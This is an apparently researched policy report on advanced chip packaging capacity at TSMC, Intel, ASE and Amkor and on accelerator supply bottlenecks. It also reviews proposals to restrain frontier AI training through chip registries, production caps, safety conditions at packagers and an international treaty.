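Control over packaging gives a government influence only while packaging is scarce and customers have no alternative supplier. Both conditions are weakening, as Intel, ASE and Amkor are adding lines that can join processors to HBM, and memory now seems to limit accelerator output at least as much as packaging does. But TSMC still makes nearly all the compute dies, whichever company packages them.

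### How Intel's EMIB works

In EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge), Intel sets small pieces of silicon into the package substrate wherever two dies have to exchange a lot of data. Ordinary substrate wiring carries everything else, so the package needs no interposer. The bridges in CoWoS-L sit in a separate interposer, which has to be large enough to hold every die.

Small bridges fit on a round wafer with little waste. Intel says it can use nearly 90% of the wafer's area with bridges, compared with about 60% with large interposers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*. The 60% is plausible, since ten interposers of 4,500 square millimetres cover 64% of a 300-millimetre wafer. The article also cites the research firm Bernstein's estimate that packaging a processor like Nvidia's Rubin costs $900 to $1,000 with CoWoS but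 a few hundred dollars with EMIB.

In earlier versions of EMIB, current had to flow around each bridge through long, resistive paths in the substrate, which was acceptable for server processors but not for accelerators with HBM4. EMIB-M adds capacitors to the bridge to steady the voltage. EMIB-T also adds through-silicon vias, so power can flow straight up through the bridge to the dies. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Intel's EMIB and Foveros advanced packaging roadmaps* lists up to eight reticles of silicon and 12 HBM stacks for EMIB-M, and 12 reticles and 24 stacks for EMIB-T in 2028.

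### Bridge packages from ASE and Amkor, and panels

FOCoS-Bridge from ASE, FO-EB from its subsidiary SPIL and S-Connect from Amkor are closer to CoWoS-L. The packager embeds silicon bridges in a moulded layer with copper wiring, attaches the dies and mounts the result on a substrate. According to the DIGITIMES forecast in 聯合新聞網, AMD plans to use all three alongside CoWoS-L for its Venice server processor. DIGITIMES expects ASE and Amkor to receive orders for 466,000 wafers of such packages in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026.

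Panel-level packaging replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel, which wastes less space at the edges. For example, a panel 310 millimetres square has only 36% more area than a 300-millimetre wafer, but it has room for 20 interposers of 60 by 75 millimetres, while the wafer holds about 10. However, large panels tend to warp when heated, and packagers need new machines to handle them.

The Taiwanese packager Powertech is due to start packaging some Venice processors on panels in the second half of 2027. TSMC is developing a panel version of CoWoS called CoPoS. On TSMC's July earnings call, Wei said the company's line for cheaper alternatives to CoWoS needed about another year to mature. CoPoS could ease the shortage, but TSMC would still control the capacity.

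| Package | Owner | Wafers a month, 2027 | Wafers a month, 2028 | Named or reported customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMIB-M and EMIB-T | Intel | 15,000–20,000 (EMIB-T only) | 40,000–45,000 (EMIB-T only) | Amazon, Microsoft, Cisco, Google |
| FOCoS-Bridge, FO-EB | ASE and SPIL | 45,000 at year-end | No figure | AMD; Nvidia for Vera |
| S-Connect | Amkor | 20,000 at year-end | No figure | AMD; Nvidia for Vera |
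| PiFO (panel) | Powertech | No figure | No figure | AMD |
| CoPoS (panel) | TSMC | In development | No figure | None |

Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid produced the Intel figures by converting EMIB-T capacity into equivalent CoWoS wafers. The ASE and Amkor figures are DIGITIMES forecasts for all their CoWoS-like packages. Nvidia's Vera is also a server processor, so only the Intel row includes much capacity that chip designers have publicly said they plan to use for accelerators.

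### Intel's customers and its new plant

UDN's *砸27億美元擴產！英特爾三大HBM廠完成認證 挑戰台積先進封裝霸主地位* reports from Intel's press briefing on 4 December 2026 that the first EMIB-T customers had finished their designs and that Intel had begun initial production of a package nine reticles in size. Intel had also qualified HBM from three major suppliers for packages of that size. In June, SK Hynix was still testing whether its memory worked reliably with EMIB.

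Intel named Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Microsoft among its EMIB customers. Microsoft committed in November, but the announcement did not specify the chips, volumes or dates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*. The largest reported order is Google's, for more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. Nvidia is reportedly evaluating Intel for a processor in its Feynman generation, also due in 2028.

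DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use EMIB-M for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google to use EMIB-T for its ninth-generation TPU in the first half of 2028. An earlier TrendForce report gave 2027 for the Google chip, so the project may have been delayed.

At about 10 accelerators per wafer, Google's order would need the equivalent of 300,000 CoWoS wafers, or 56% to 63% of a year's output at the capacity that analysts expect Intel to have in 2028. A customer that turned to Intel after losing its place at TSMC might therefore have to wait there too.

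Intel plans to spend $2.7 billion in 2027 and 2028 to equip its new packaging plant in Penang, and Amkor is helping it add EMIB assembly capacity. Hardwareluxx's *Intel Foundry konkretisiert EMIB-T* cautions that a finished design does not amount to volume production, and that Intel has not said when Penang will offer each process in quantity.

### How long it takes to move a chip

A designer cannot simply send dies made for CoWoS to Intel. The small contacts on a die have to match the wiring beneath it, and a die for EMIB needs very fine contacts above the bridges and can use coarser ones elsewhere. Moving an existing accelerator involves roughly these steps:

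1. The designer rearranges the contacts and connections at the edges of the die, then redesigns the power supply and substrate.
2. The packager builds test vehicles, which are trial packages for finding faults in the design and the process. Intel worked on more than 20 for outside customers in 2026.
3. The memory maker and packager check that the HBM works reliably in the new package.
4. The designer completes the final design, and the foundry makes new wafers.
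5. The packager makes the first products, tests their reliability and raises its yield.

Google's TPU is the best guide to how long such a move takes. Tom's Hardware noted in April 2026 that MediaTek was reportedly recruiting engineers with EMIB experience in November 2025. 周 reports speculation that the first finished EMIB-T design is MediaTek's TPU for Google. If production starts in the first half of 2028, the move will have taken at least two years, even for a new chip designed for EMIB.

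Two to three years is a better estimate for changing packagers than the roughly five years Wei gave in July for choosing a new technology partner, preparing capacity and reaching high volume. He was answering a question about rival foundries, and later called wafer making and packaging "two different things", so his figure applies mainly to wafers. A designer that has already qualified a second packager, as AMD plans to do for Venice, could move orders within months if that packager had spare capacity.

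### What limits accelerator output now

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and of HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of wafers on 3- to 5-nanometre processes. Epoch concluded that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year.

One per cent of the 2025 wafer supply was about 33,000 wafers. With 45 good Blackwell dies per wafer and two dies per accelerator, that would have been enough for about 740,000 accelerators. Packaging them at 16 per wafer would have taken 46,000 CoWoS wafers, or nearly 8% of the year's supply. Accelerator designers could outbid phone companies for a few more wafers, but hardly anyone else had CoWoS capacity to give up.

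The memory share is weaker evidence because Epoch compared purchases with the size of the HBM market in dollars, not with what the factories could have made. Since almost nobody else buys HBM, these four companies would have a high share even if the memory makers had idle lines. Better evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), which says all three HBM makers are effectively sold out and that customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. According to the same analysis, memory replaced packaging as the main bottleneck in early 2025, and the HBM shortage should last through 2027.

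Epoch's data end in 2025. The table adds more recent evidence on each input.

| Input | Evidence of a shortage | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Wei said in July 2026 that it was limiting his customers' growth | TrendForce expects slight relief by 2027 |
| 3 nm and 2 nm wafers | Wei called the gap between demand and supply "very big" in July | New 3 nm plants open in 2027 and 2028 |
| HBM | Suppliers effectively sold out | Short through 2027, according to Epoch |
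| Substrates | TrendForce reported shortages in April 2026 | No forecast |
| Test time | Wei said testers were in short supply | Longer tests for newer chips |
| Electric power | TSMC says its customers are well prepared | Differs by site |

techsoda, in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, a newsletter from July 2026, agrees with Epoch that the limit has moved from packaging to HBM. Nvidia approved three HBM4 suppliers in June, but SK Hynix still has about 60% to 70% of the allocation for Rubin. On the other side, Chen reported in September that CoWoS was still short, along with 3- and 2-nanometre wafers.

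These accounts can all be right, because different chip designers face different shortages. TrendForce reports that Nvidia secured wafers, CoWoS capacity, HBM and substrates early, as well as T-glass, a glass cloth that keeps substrates from warping. Google was slower and ran short of key components. It reportedly cut its 2026 TPU target by a million because it could not get enough CoWoS capacity. Packaging limited Google at a time when memory was probably the tighter constraint for the industry.

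Wafer supply is also becoming a harder limit. The 12% share dates from before the main accelerator families moved to 3 nanometres, where SemiAnalysis expected AI to take almost 60% of output in 2026. AI chip companies can still outbid phone makers for some wafers, but fewer than before. EMIB does not increase wafer supply, and it may worsen the substrate shortage because it needs large substrates with embedded silicon bridges.

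Electricity supply limits how many accelerators a company can run, but it doesn't directly limit how many TSMC can make. According to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, TSMC's managers said in January 2026 that the large cloud companies had planned their electricity supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's wafers were the main bottleneck. TSMC has an interest in telling investors that its chips will not sit unused, although it has since checked data centres itself.

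HBM most likely limits total accelerator output in December 2026, with 3-nanometre wafers close behind and packaging still the limit for some designers.

### Why moving packaging slots may change nothing

An accelerator needs all of its parts, so the scarcest one sets the output. For an accelerator with two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, packaged at 9.8 per wafer:

accelerators = the smallest of (compute dies ÷ 2), (HBM stacks ÷ 8) and (packaging wafers × 9.8)

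Suppose designer A has packaging for 1 million accelerators but HBM for only 800,000. Designer B has packaging for 200,000 but HBM for only 150,000. Both have more than enough dies. A government wants B to produce more, so it moves packaging slots from A to B. Accelerator figures in the table are in thousands.

| Decision | A: packaging / HBM | A's output | B: packaging / HBM | B's output | Total |
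|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 / 800 | 800 | 200 / 150 | 150 | 950 |
| Move packaging for 100 | 900 / 800 | 800 | 300 / 150 | 150 | 950 |
| Move packaging and HBM for 100 | 900 / 700 | 700 | 300 / 250 | 250 | 950 |
| Move packaging for 300, no HBM | 700 / 800 | 700 | 500 / 150 | 150 | 850 |

Moving 10,200 wafers' worth of packaging capacity from A to B doesn't change the output of either, because A had spare slots and B lacks the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to use its new ones. B's output rises only if it also receives 800,000 HBM stacks. If the government moves more slots than A can spare but no memory, A produces 100,000 fewer accelerators and B's output stays the same.

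To help B, the government would therefore need the cooperation of SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron as well as TSMC. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, so Seoul may have more influence over B's output than Taipei does. The stacks would also have to be compatible with B's accelerator.

Export controls have already helped shift memory from Chinese buyers to American ones. Epoch estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before American controls closed that market. The four American designers' share of world supply jumped in the next quarter, which Epoch attributes to both the loss of Chinese demand and the designers' own growing orders.

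### Where a refused order could go

If a rule barred TSMC from packaging a customer's accelerators starting in January 2027 but still let it make the dies, how much of the packaging could the customer place elsewhere?

The alternatives to TSMC would have little spare capacity in the first year. If ASE and Amkor start 2027 with a combined capacity of 15,000 wafers a month and rise steadily to the 65,000 that DIGITIMES forecasts, they can process about 480,000 wafers that year. Customers should already want 466,000 of those, which leaves 14,000. Intel might have capacity for up to about 10,000 more. But an accelerator designed only for CoWoS could use almost none of this spare capacity, because its designer would still be working on the new package.

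By the end of 2029, redesign would no longer be the main obstacle. Even if ASE and Amkor stopped expanding in 2027 and Intel in 2028, the three companies could process 1.26 to 1.32 million wafers a year. The estimates below assume that a quarter to a half of this capacity would be available to the refused customer.

| Customer's yearly order | Within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 wafers, designed only for CoWoS | Almost none | All |
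| 100,000 wafers, other packagers already qualified | About 15–25% | All |
| Nvidia, about 1.2 million wafers | 2% at most | About a quarter to a half |

A customer that paid more than the server-processor companies could take some of their places and exceed the one-year estimate. The three-year estimate could be too low, since a large order refused by TSMC would give Intel and Amkor a reason to build faster. It could be too high if Google and Amazon fill Intel's lines first. In either case, a restriction on TSMC's packaging lines would hurt most in the first two years and less after that, and small designers would escape it more completely than Nvidia.

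The effect also depends on which government writes the rule. If Taiwan imposed it on every packager in its territory, ASE's Taiwanese lines would be closed to the customer too, leaving mainly Amkor and Intel. American rules could apply to all of these companies through the tools they use, so moving to another plant would not avoid a US licence requirement on the finished chip. But a rule that named CoWoS would not cover EMIB, which does the same job without an interposer. Regulators could instead describe what the package does, such as joining a processor to HBM.

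### Why TSMC may remain indispensable

Many in the industry doubt that customers will leave TSMC in large numbers. In October, Wei said CoWoS remained customers' top choice and had satisfactory yields, according to Focus Taiwan. On TSMC's October earnings call, he also said he believed no other company was making five-reticle packages in volume. Intel's claim to be the only company producing at nine reticles is consistent with this, because Intel is describing a first production run. As of June 2026, no named outside AI customer was using EMIB in volume.

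Yield is also a serious concern. Mujtaba, in *Intel’s EMIB Hits 90% Yield as Analyst Signals Foundry Breakthrough*, reported an analyst's estimate of 90% for EMIB in April 2026, compared with over 98% for CoWoS. If the dies and memory in a package cost $10,000, the lower yield adds about $900 to the cost of each working accelerator:

$10,000 × (1 ÷ 0.90 − 1 ÷ 0.98) ≈ $907

That would cancel the several hundred dollars that EMIB saves on packaging. It would also waste scarce memory. To produce a million working accelerators, a line with a 90% yield would need about 730,000 more HBM stacks than one with a 98% yield, enough for another 90,000 accelerators. The gap may have narrowed since April, because Intel says EMIB-T yields are improving faster than it had planned for the end of the year. However, Intel gave no figure at its December briefing.

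Tom's Hardware expects Google, Meta and other designers of custom chips that need less memory bandwidth to adopt EMIB sooner, while the graphics processors that need the most bandwidth stay on CoWoS longer. Nvidia, the largest CoWoS customer, would then be among the slowest to switch.

Wafer supply is the best reason to think TSMC will stay indispensable. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 contain TSMC dies even when Intel packages them. TrendForce considers Samsung and Intel behind TSMC at 3 nanometres. A designer that started looking for another foundry today might not reach high volume until about 2031, based on Wei's estimate of five years. If a government could make TSMC refuse a customer both wafers and packaging, new packaging lines in Penang would be of little use to that customer, because it would have no dies to send there.

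## Proposals to limit frontier training through chip supply

The export rules in force in December 2026 mostly sort buyers by nationality. A Chinese company normally cannot buy Nvidia's Blackwells, while an American developer can buy any number of them and train any model it likes. No government currently withholds chips from a developer because its training looks unsafe. Several researchers have proposed using chip supply to restrain dangerous AI development by developers of any nationality. They are mainly concerned with frontier training, meaning runs at or near the largest scale yet attempted.

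### The case for governing AI through hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than the other two inputs to AI development, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, but two developers cannot use the same computing capacity at once, and whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. The table lists the four properties that, according to the paper, make hardware governable, and compares each with conditions at a packaging plant.

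| Property | General argument | At the packaging plant |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Frontier training needs large data centres that use a lot of power | Partly: the plants are easy to find, but training happens later and elsewhere |
| Excludable | The holder of a chip can refuse access to it | Yes, until the accelerator leaves |
| Quantifiable | Regulators can count chips and measure their performance | Yes: the packager knows the dies, memory and test results |
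| Made by few firms | A few companies dominate key steps | Yes, although Intel, ASE and Amkor are expanding |

Governments could therefore use packaging plants to count accelerators or hold them back, but would learn little there about what the chips are for. Sastry and colleagues cite chip design, lithography and wafer fabrication as examples of concentration in the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, add CoWoS and HBM, and argue that governments could halt production because so few plants are involved.

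### Keeping the supply chain concentrated

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) examines whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide they must. It describes 15 ways they could lose that ability, including untracked chips, better algorithms, the release of a dangerous model, and companies powerful enough to block regulation. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, because so few plants make them. He wants governments to preserve that advantage by letting chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to accept future inspections.

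He mentions wafer plants, HBM and extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, but not packaging. His argument extends easily to packaging, but it conflicts with efforts by governments and chip designers to find alternatives to TSMC's plants in Taiwan. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), for example, calls for the United States to make its own high-end chips because of the risks around Taiwan, and also to track chips closely.

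The two aims are compatible up to a point, because inspectors care more about the number of companies and governments they must deal with than the number of sites. A TSMC packaging line in Arizona adds a site but no new company. Intel's plant in Penang adds another company and requires Malaysia's cooperation. A large Chinese packager that used only Chinese tools would be a much bigger problem, since neither Washington nor Taipei could make it report.

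### Registries, production caps and safety conditions

The mildest proposal is a registry of who holds each chip. In the version that Sastry and colleagues describe, wafer plants, assembly and test firms, and end users would help track chips, and each chip would carry an identifier that is hard to remove. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks a registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That list now looks too short, because if Intel packages Google's TPUs, TSMC can report how many dies it made but not how many became working accelerators.

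*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes a registry of production volumes, specifications and sales. An international body, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would coordinate reports and inspections.

Some proposals go further and cap chip production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests that inspectors could check that a wafer plant makes no more than a set number of chips, or that it makes only authorized designs. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations but only two include production caps.

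Sastry and colleagues explain that an annual quota would raise prices, which would hurt buyers who already struggle to afford chips, and would discourage investment in plants that take years to build. They also note that it would give the government no direct say over who receives the chips.

One proposal is a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices and control their release. In one version, officials review AI progress every six months. If it seems too fast, they might fill half of each order and keep the rest for at least another six months. Half of six months' supply would cost about $195 billion, assuming the output DIGITIMES expects in 2027 and a price of $30,000 per accelerator. The chips would lose value in storage, though the reserve could rent them out for less risky work.

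The paper suggests that the Defense Production Act could give the American government's orders priority, but the Act does not apply to TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

Under Belfield's proposal, a company that refused to follow its government's safety rules on frontier AI could not accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. He would apply the same condition to countries through a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that an international agency had found to comply with agreed safeguards. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an agreement under which countries would impose requirements on their own hardware makers and restrict exports to countries that do not sign.

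### The draft agreement that includes packaging

The most detailed treatment of packaging is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of current AI development. The paper contains a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

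The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, somewhat less compute than developers used to train several models available in 2025. To enforce this, inspectors would monitor the fabrication of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and logic chips, along with testing, packaging and assembly, then follow each new chip to a declared data centre. If inspectors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips. Countries would update their registers of chip clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

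The draft would also reverse part of current American policy. Sales of AI chips between members, including China, would have a presumption of approval. Sales of chipmaking equipment, including advanced packaging tools, would need the agreement of both the United States and China.

| Proposal | Where it acts | Does it cover packaging? |
|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues, registry | Wafer plants, assembly and test firms, users | Yes |
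| Scher and colleagues, treaty | The whole supply chain | Yes, including packaging tools |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, tracking regime | Fabrication to installation | Yes, and names CoWoS |
| Belfield, registry and agreement | Six companies at first, then countries | Partly, through TSMC; needs OSATs and Intel |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, registry | Chipmakers and wafer plants | Needs extending to separate packagers |
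| Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, inspections | Wafer plants | Needs extending |
| Aguirre, agreement | Hardware makers and exports | Only if packagers count as hardware makers |

### A register, a cap and a safety condition at the packager

Scher and colleagues leave the details of how to monitor plants to a future annex. One possible design would combine a register of accelerators at the packager, a cap on each buyer's holdings, and safety terms for buyers who want to exceed the cap.

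The packager would record each accelerator's serial number, computing power, memory, designer and first buyer during final testing. It would also count incoming dies and HBM stacks so that inspectors could compare them with the finished output. A packager that received parts for a million B200s and reported a yield of 95% when the true yield was 98% could hide 30,000 working accelerators, with the computing power of about 68,000 H100s. Packagers would therefore have to keep failed packages until an inspector had watched them being destroyed. The draft treaty has a similar rule for broken chips.

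The cap would apply to all the accelerators a developer controls, including rented ones, regardless of who designed them. A cap on one designer's share of CoWoS would barely constrain a single training run. The cap would also apply to total holdings, because a developer could get around an annual limit by stockpiling chips.

The right size for the cap depends on how large a training run governments want to prevent. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that rate, it would complete about 1.25 × 10²² operations in a year. The table uses limits that Koopmanschap and Barten list for three of the proposals.

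| Training limit (operations) | Proposed by | H100s needed to reach it in a year | B200s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | 80 | 35 |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 800 | 350 |
| 10²⁷ | Aguirre | 80,000 | 35,000 |

No packaging rule could reliably stop a buyer from collecting 35 B200s, which fit on three CoWoS wafers. A cap equivalent to 80,000 H100s is more realistic, but it would be far too low for a company that also needs accelerators to serve hundreds of millions of users. That figure works better as a threshold above which buyers would have to accept safety terms for all their accelerators, old and new. Buyers below it would only have to identify themselves.

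Belfield's ideas for domestic regulation provide a reasonable set of terms: a risk assessment before each frontier run, stronger security, audits of data centres and independent tests before release. Inspectors would have to do much of the checking at first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that meters built into chips to record their computation would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely. If work began now, they would become common between 2032 and 2034.

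### Who would decide, and when

The United States, Taiwan and South Korea could set the cap and the terms through a joint board, since they have authority over most of the relevant packaging and HBM companies. National regulators would judge whether a developer met the terms. Packagers such as TSMC would only check for a valid certificate, so they would not have to decide which AI companies were safe. Under the draft treaty, by contrast, the United States and China would each have a veto. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

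American export law could not cover the whole scheme. An accelerator shipped from Taiwan to a data centre in Virginia is neither an export from the United States nor a shipment between two foreign countries, so BIS cannot use export licensing to withhold it from an American developer. Congress would have to pass a new law, or Taiwan would have to refuse to permit the export to its most important ally.

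For a training run that starts in July 2028, the board would follow the production schedule:

| Date | Decision | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Provisional allowance for each large buyer | Declared holdings and designers' forecasts |
| August 2027 | Final allowance, before the last wafers start | Updated orders and packagers' registers |
| January 2028 | Release of finished accelerators | Test records and safety certificates |

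Many accelerators would have no known user in August 2027, because Nvidia sells through server makers. The board could give Nvidia an allowance for unassigned chips and require a certificate when a server maker delivers them. This would weaken the packager's role, but otherwise every designer would have to name its customers a year early, and many of those names would be wrong.

If a developer lost its certificate while its chips were in production but before bonding, the packager could store the dies and use the HBM in another compatible product. After bonding, the packager should usually finish the accelerators and hold them in sealed storage, because removing the memory could ruin it. Nvidia could sell its accelerators to another approved buyer, but Google's TPUs would be harder to sell because Google designs them for its own data centres. It seems fair for a developer that broke the terms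 to bear the loss, and for governments to pay if they changed the rules after wafer production had started.

### Installed chips and better algorithms

The scheme would begin with a large stock of chips already installed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million more are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

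A government that controls the supply of new chips has some influence over existing ones, because it can require developers to accept terms on the chips they already have before they receive more. Belfield thinks this influence would last, since companies need each new generation to remain competitive. But a developer with the equivalent of a million H100s could refuse the terms, receive no new chips, and still complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about a month. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if new production soon makes them a small share of the total, so their proposed treaty would require countries to find and declare existing clusters within 120 days.

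Better algorithms would weaken the cap every year. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. The table shows how far a cap of 80,000 H100s would have to fall to keep preventing the same abilities.

| Years after the cap begins | If needs fall 3-fold a year | If needs fall 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27,000 | 1,300 |
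| 2 | 8,900 | 22 |
| 3 | 3,000 | Less than 1 |

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly from their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 is hard to tell from an ordinary commercial building, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. The cap would fall below 10,000 in less than two years at the slow rate and in about six months at the fast rate, after which a developer could hide a dangerous cluster much more easily.

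Sastry and colleagues argue that as long as larger runs keep producing better models, the most capable models will still come from the few developers with the most computing power, and a cap can slow those developers. It might also give others time to build defences before the same abilities become cheap. This is a good argument for a temporary delay. To prevent anyone from obtaining a particular ability for decades, governments would also have to restrict research into better algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose. That would be much more intrusive than counting accelerators at packaging plants such as those in Chiayi.

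### Who gains from the power to refuse

A board that can withhold accelerators could ruin an AI company. Sastry and colleagues warn that powerful companies might capture such a regulator, or that a government might use it to suppress dissent. Officials sometimes use rules for purposes other than the original one. The American government's 15% share of Nvidia's H20 sales to China is an example.

Large developers could also benefit. They can afford lawyers and auditors, and a newcomer might need years of permitted purchases to match the chips they already have installed. Barnett's advice to restrict small buyers' direct purchases and offer them cloud access instead would make chips easier to track, but it would also make those buyers more dependent on companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which develop AI themselves.

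Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse, because the first people to control a superintelligence, possibly as few as one to ten, might gain unrivalled power. This is a serious answer for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but it does little to reassure those who mainly worry about ordinary favouritism by officials.

Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale computing from the controls, review the controls regularly and add procedural safeguards. Under the scheme described here, the board could publish its terms, decide within a fixed time and give written reasons that a court could review. If the cap had an expiry date, governments would have to justify it again to renew it. These measures would protect a start-up from an arbitrary refusal better than they would protect the public from a board too close to the largest developers.

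### Decisions before the evidence exists

The board would have to set provisional allowances 19 months before the July 2028 run. At the slow rate of algorithmic progress, the same training would need 5.7 times less computing power by the time of the run. The board would also be judging a model that its developer might not yet have designed. Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows how much proliferation is too much, or can tell before training what a model will be able to do.

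He concludes that governments should act early, because they may recognize a point of no return only after passing it. Scher and colleagues likewise favour cautious limits. But the same uncertainty could justify almost any cap, including one that delays useful medical research for no benefit. A cap that proved too strict could also take years to undo if TSMC and its competitors had cancelled new plants.

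The case for acting early is much stronger for the register than for the cap, because the register costs little and leaves production unchanged. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes between building an "Off Switch", the ability to halt dangerous AI development, and using it. Packagers could start recording serial numbers in 2027 without any agreement about how dangerous the next models will be. Governments could then tie the cap to later evidence, such as a failed safety test, but by then they might only be able to stop the release of finished accelerators.

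### Retaliation and rival supply chains

A country that cannot buy accelerators has a strong reason to smuggle them or make its own. Sastry and colleagues warn that, over time, China could build a supply chain without American involvement, which would reduce everyone else's ability to govern AI through hardware. China might also retaliate by restricting exports of goods it controls, as it did in the Nexperia dispute.

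Belfield replies that existing export controls already create these incentives, and that his agreement would at least let China regain access by meeting the safeguards. This is a reasonable answer for China, but it is less convincing for countries such as the United Arab Emirates, which can now receive advanced chips and would face a new condition. Belfield concedes that they might resent it, much as some countries resent the NPT for dividing the world into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not.

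The draft treaty deals with rival suppliers by including China from the start, so that inspectors could enter Chinese packaging plants too. The proposal acknowledges that neither government is currently worried enough to sign it. Without China, a cap imposed through TSMC, Intel, ASE and Amkor could still restrain most of the world's frontier developers for several years, because Chinese companies remain short of HBM. But it would restrain American developers most, and the pressure to lift it would grow as CXMT's yield improved.
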